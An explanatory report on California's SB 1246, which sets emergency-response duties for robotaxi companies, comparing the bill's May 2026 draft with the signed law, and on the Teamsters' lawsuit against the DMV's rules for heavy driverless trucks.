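Cities complain that they have to deal with driverless cars they had no power to refuse. Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of the state's association of cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, explained that the law in force in August 2026 didn't require companies to send anyone to the scene when their cars crashed or blocked a road. Theresa Rutherford, who leads the city and county workers' union SEIU 1021, says in EIN Presswire's *Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246 Strengthening Oversight and Public Safety Standards* that companies should not be able to "shift the costs of malfunctioning technology onto local governments".

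There is good evidence that driverless cars burden emergency services, though nobody has published the total cost. During the San Francisco blackout, dispatchers had to call Waymo 31 times to get cars moved. In July 2026, NHTSA told developers that it saw "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

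Cortese's Senate Bill 1246, sponsored by the union SEIU California, was meant to make the companies deal with it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, but lawmakers had already removed some of its strictest requirements.

| | Bill in May 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | At least one for every five passenger cars | No fixed ratio |
| Location of remote staff | Everyone in the United States, with a California license | Remote drivers only, in the United States, with a license valid in California |
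| Technicians at the scene | Maximum arrival times set by the DMV | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on reasonable arrival times |
| Blocking emergency crews | Fine of $10,000 | Fine of up to $10,000 if the car is still in the way 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician |
| Public statistics | Monthly, including how often remote staff stepped in | Quarterly, on crashes, blockages and the companies' responses |

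The law takes effect on July 1, 2028. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that other violations can cost a company up to $5,000.

The staffing ratio shows how hard it is to turn a real problem into a rule. With 3,000 cars on the road, a company would have needed 600 remote agents on duty, while Waymo had about 70. The Assembly Committee on Transportation cited a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervise automated vehicles best when watching about five. With three, they interfered too much, and with more than nine, they began to miss things. But the study's participants watched vehicles continuously, while Waymo's agents only answer requests, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

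The ratio would probably have helped in a blackout, but it would also have left hundreds of agents idle on an ordinary day. The committee removed it, arguing that higher ratios could still be safe and that the technology would improve. The law instead requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. This ensures that the connections can handle a surge, but not that enough agents will be available. A compulsory drill with artificial requests would test the staffing too.

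The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, the developers' lobby group, opposed the bill because California's new rules on emergency calls were about to take effect. It said lawmakers should first see how those rules worked, and pointed to the training its members give firefighters and police. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the bill would reset two years of work on the state's rules. Waiting would have produced better evidence, but the burden would have fallen on cities in the meantime.

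The dispute was also about jobs. SEIU argued that driverless cars replace American workers, so the new remote jobs should be in the United States. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the final law requires only remote drivers to be in the country. Of the seven companies that answered Markey, only Tesla uses remote driving, so Waymo can keep its advisers abroad. The version before the Assembly in July also required any outside firm supplying technicians to employ at least 50. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) called this "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure, since a small tow company might reach a stuck car sooner, but noted that it could create jobs.

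### The Teamsters and driverless trucks

The dispute over trucks is more openly about jobs. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills that would have required a human safety operator in every heavy self-driving truck, and Newsom vetoed both. Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2024) reported that Cortese said during the 2024 debate that he didn't want to meet "an 80,000-pound unoccupied AV coming the other way". The DMV's April 2026 rules opened the state's roads to heavy self-driving trucks.

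Teamsters California, a union with 250,000 members, sued the DMV on procedural grounds in early August 2026. State law requires a detailed economic study of any regulation expected to cost or benefit the state by more than $50 million in a year. The DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million and did no such study. The union puts the direct cost at almost $288 million in the first year, or $576 million with indirect costs, according to Riquelmy in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. Much of the difference is money that truck companies would spend in California on buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians. The court therefore has to decide whether the DMV should have counted that spending.

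The DMV declined to comment on the lawsuit. William Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the department had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions, and that calling the decision rushed was "revisionist history".

The union also argues that the trucks are unsafe. Its co-chair Peter Finn pointed to Waymo's cars in the blackout as evidence that driverless vehicles can't handle the unexpected, and warned about 26,000-pound trucks doing the same at 65 mph. Riggs replied that human truck drivers fall asleep, get distracted and drive while impaired. However, Waymo's trouble with dark traffic lights is weak evidence of how a truck would perform on a freeway, and the failings of human drivers don't show that the software does better. Researchers could answer the question with crash rates for driverless trucks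 on comparable roads, but not with Waymo's city mileage.

Estimates of the jobs at risk vary widely. The Los Angeles Times counts more than 130,000 freight drivers in California, while according to the lawsuit, more than 200,000 drivers could eventually lose their jobs. *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk, 2026) reports a union figure of around 400,000. Eyal Cohen, the head of Humble Robotics, doesn't expect trucks to replace drivers soon, and Riggs expects new work in maintenance and logistics. An economic study could narrow the range of these estimates and show whether displaced drivers would be likely to get the new jobs.

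The Teamsters want the court to set the rules aside until the DMV completes that study and consults the public. The study would not show whether the trucks are safe, and proof of their safety would not resolve the union's objection, because trucks that drive better are likely to replace more drivers.
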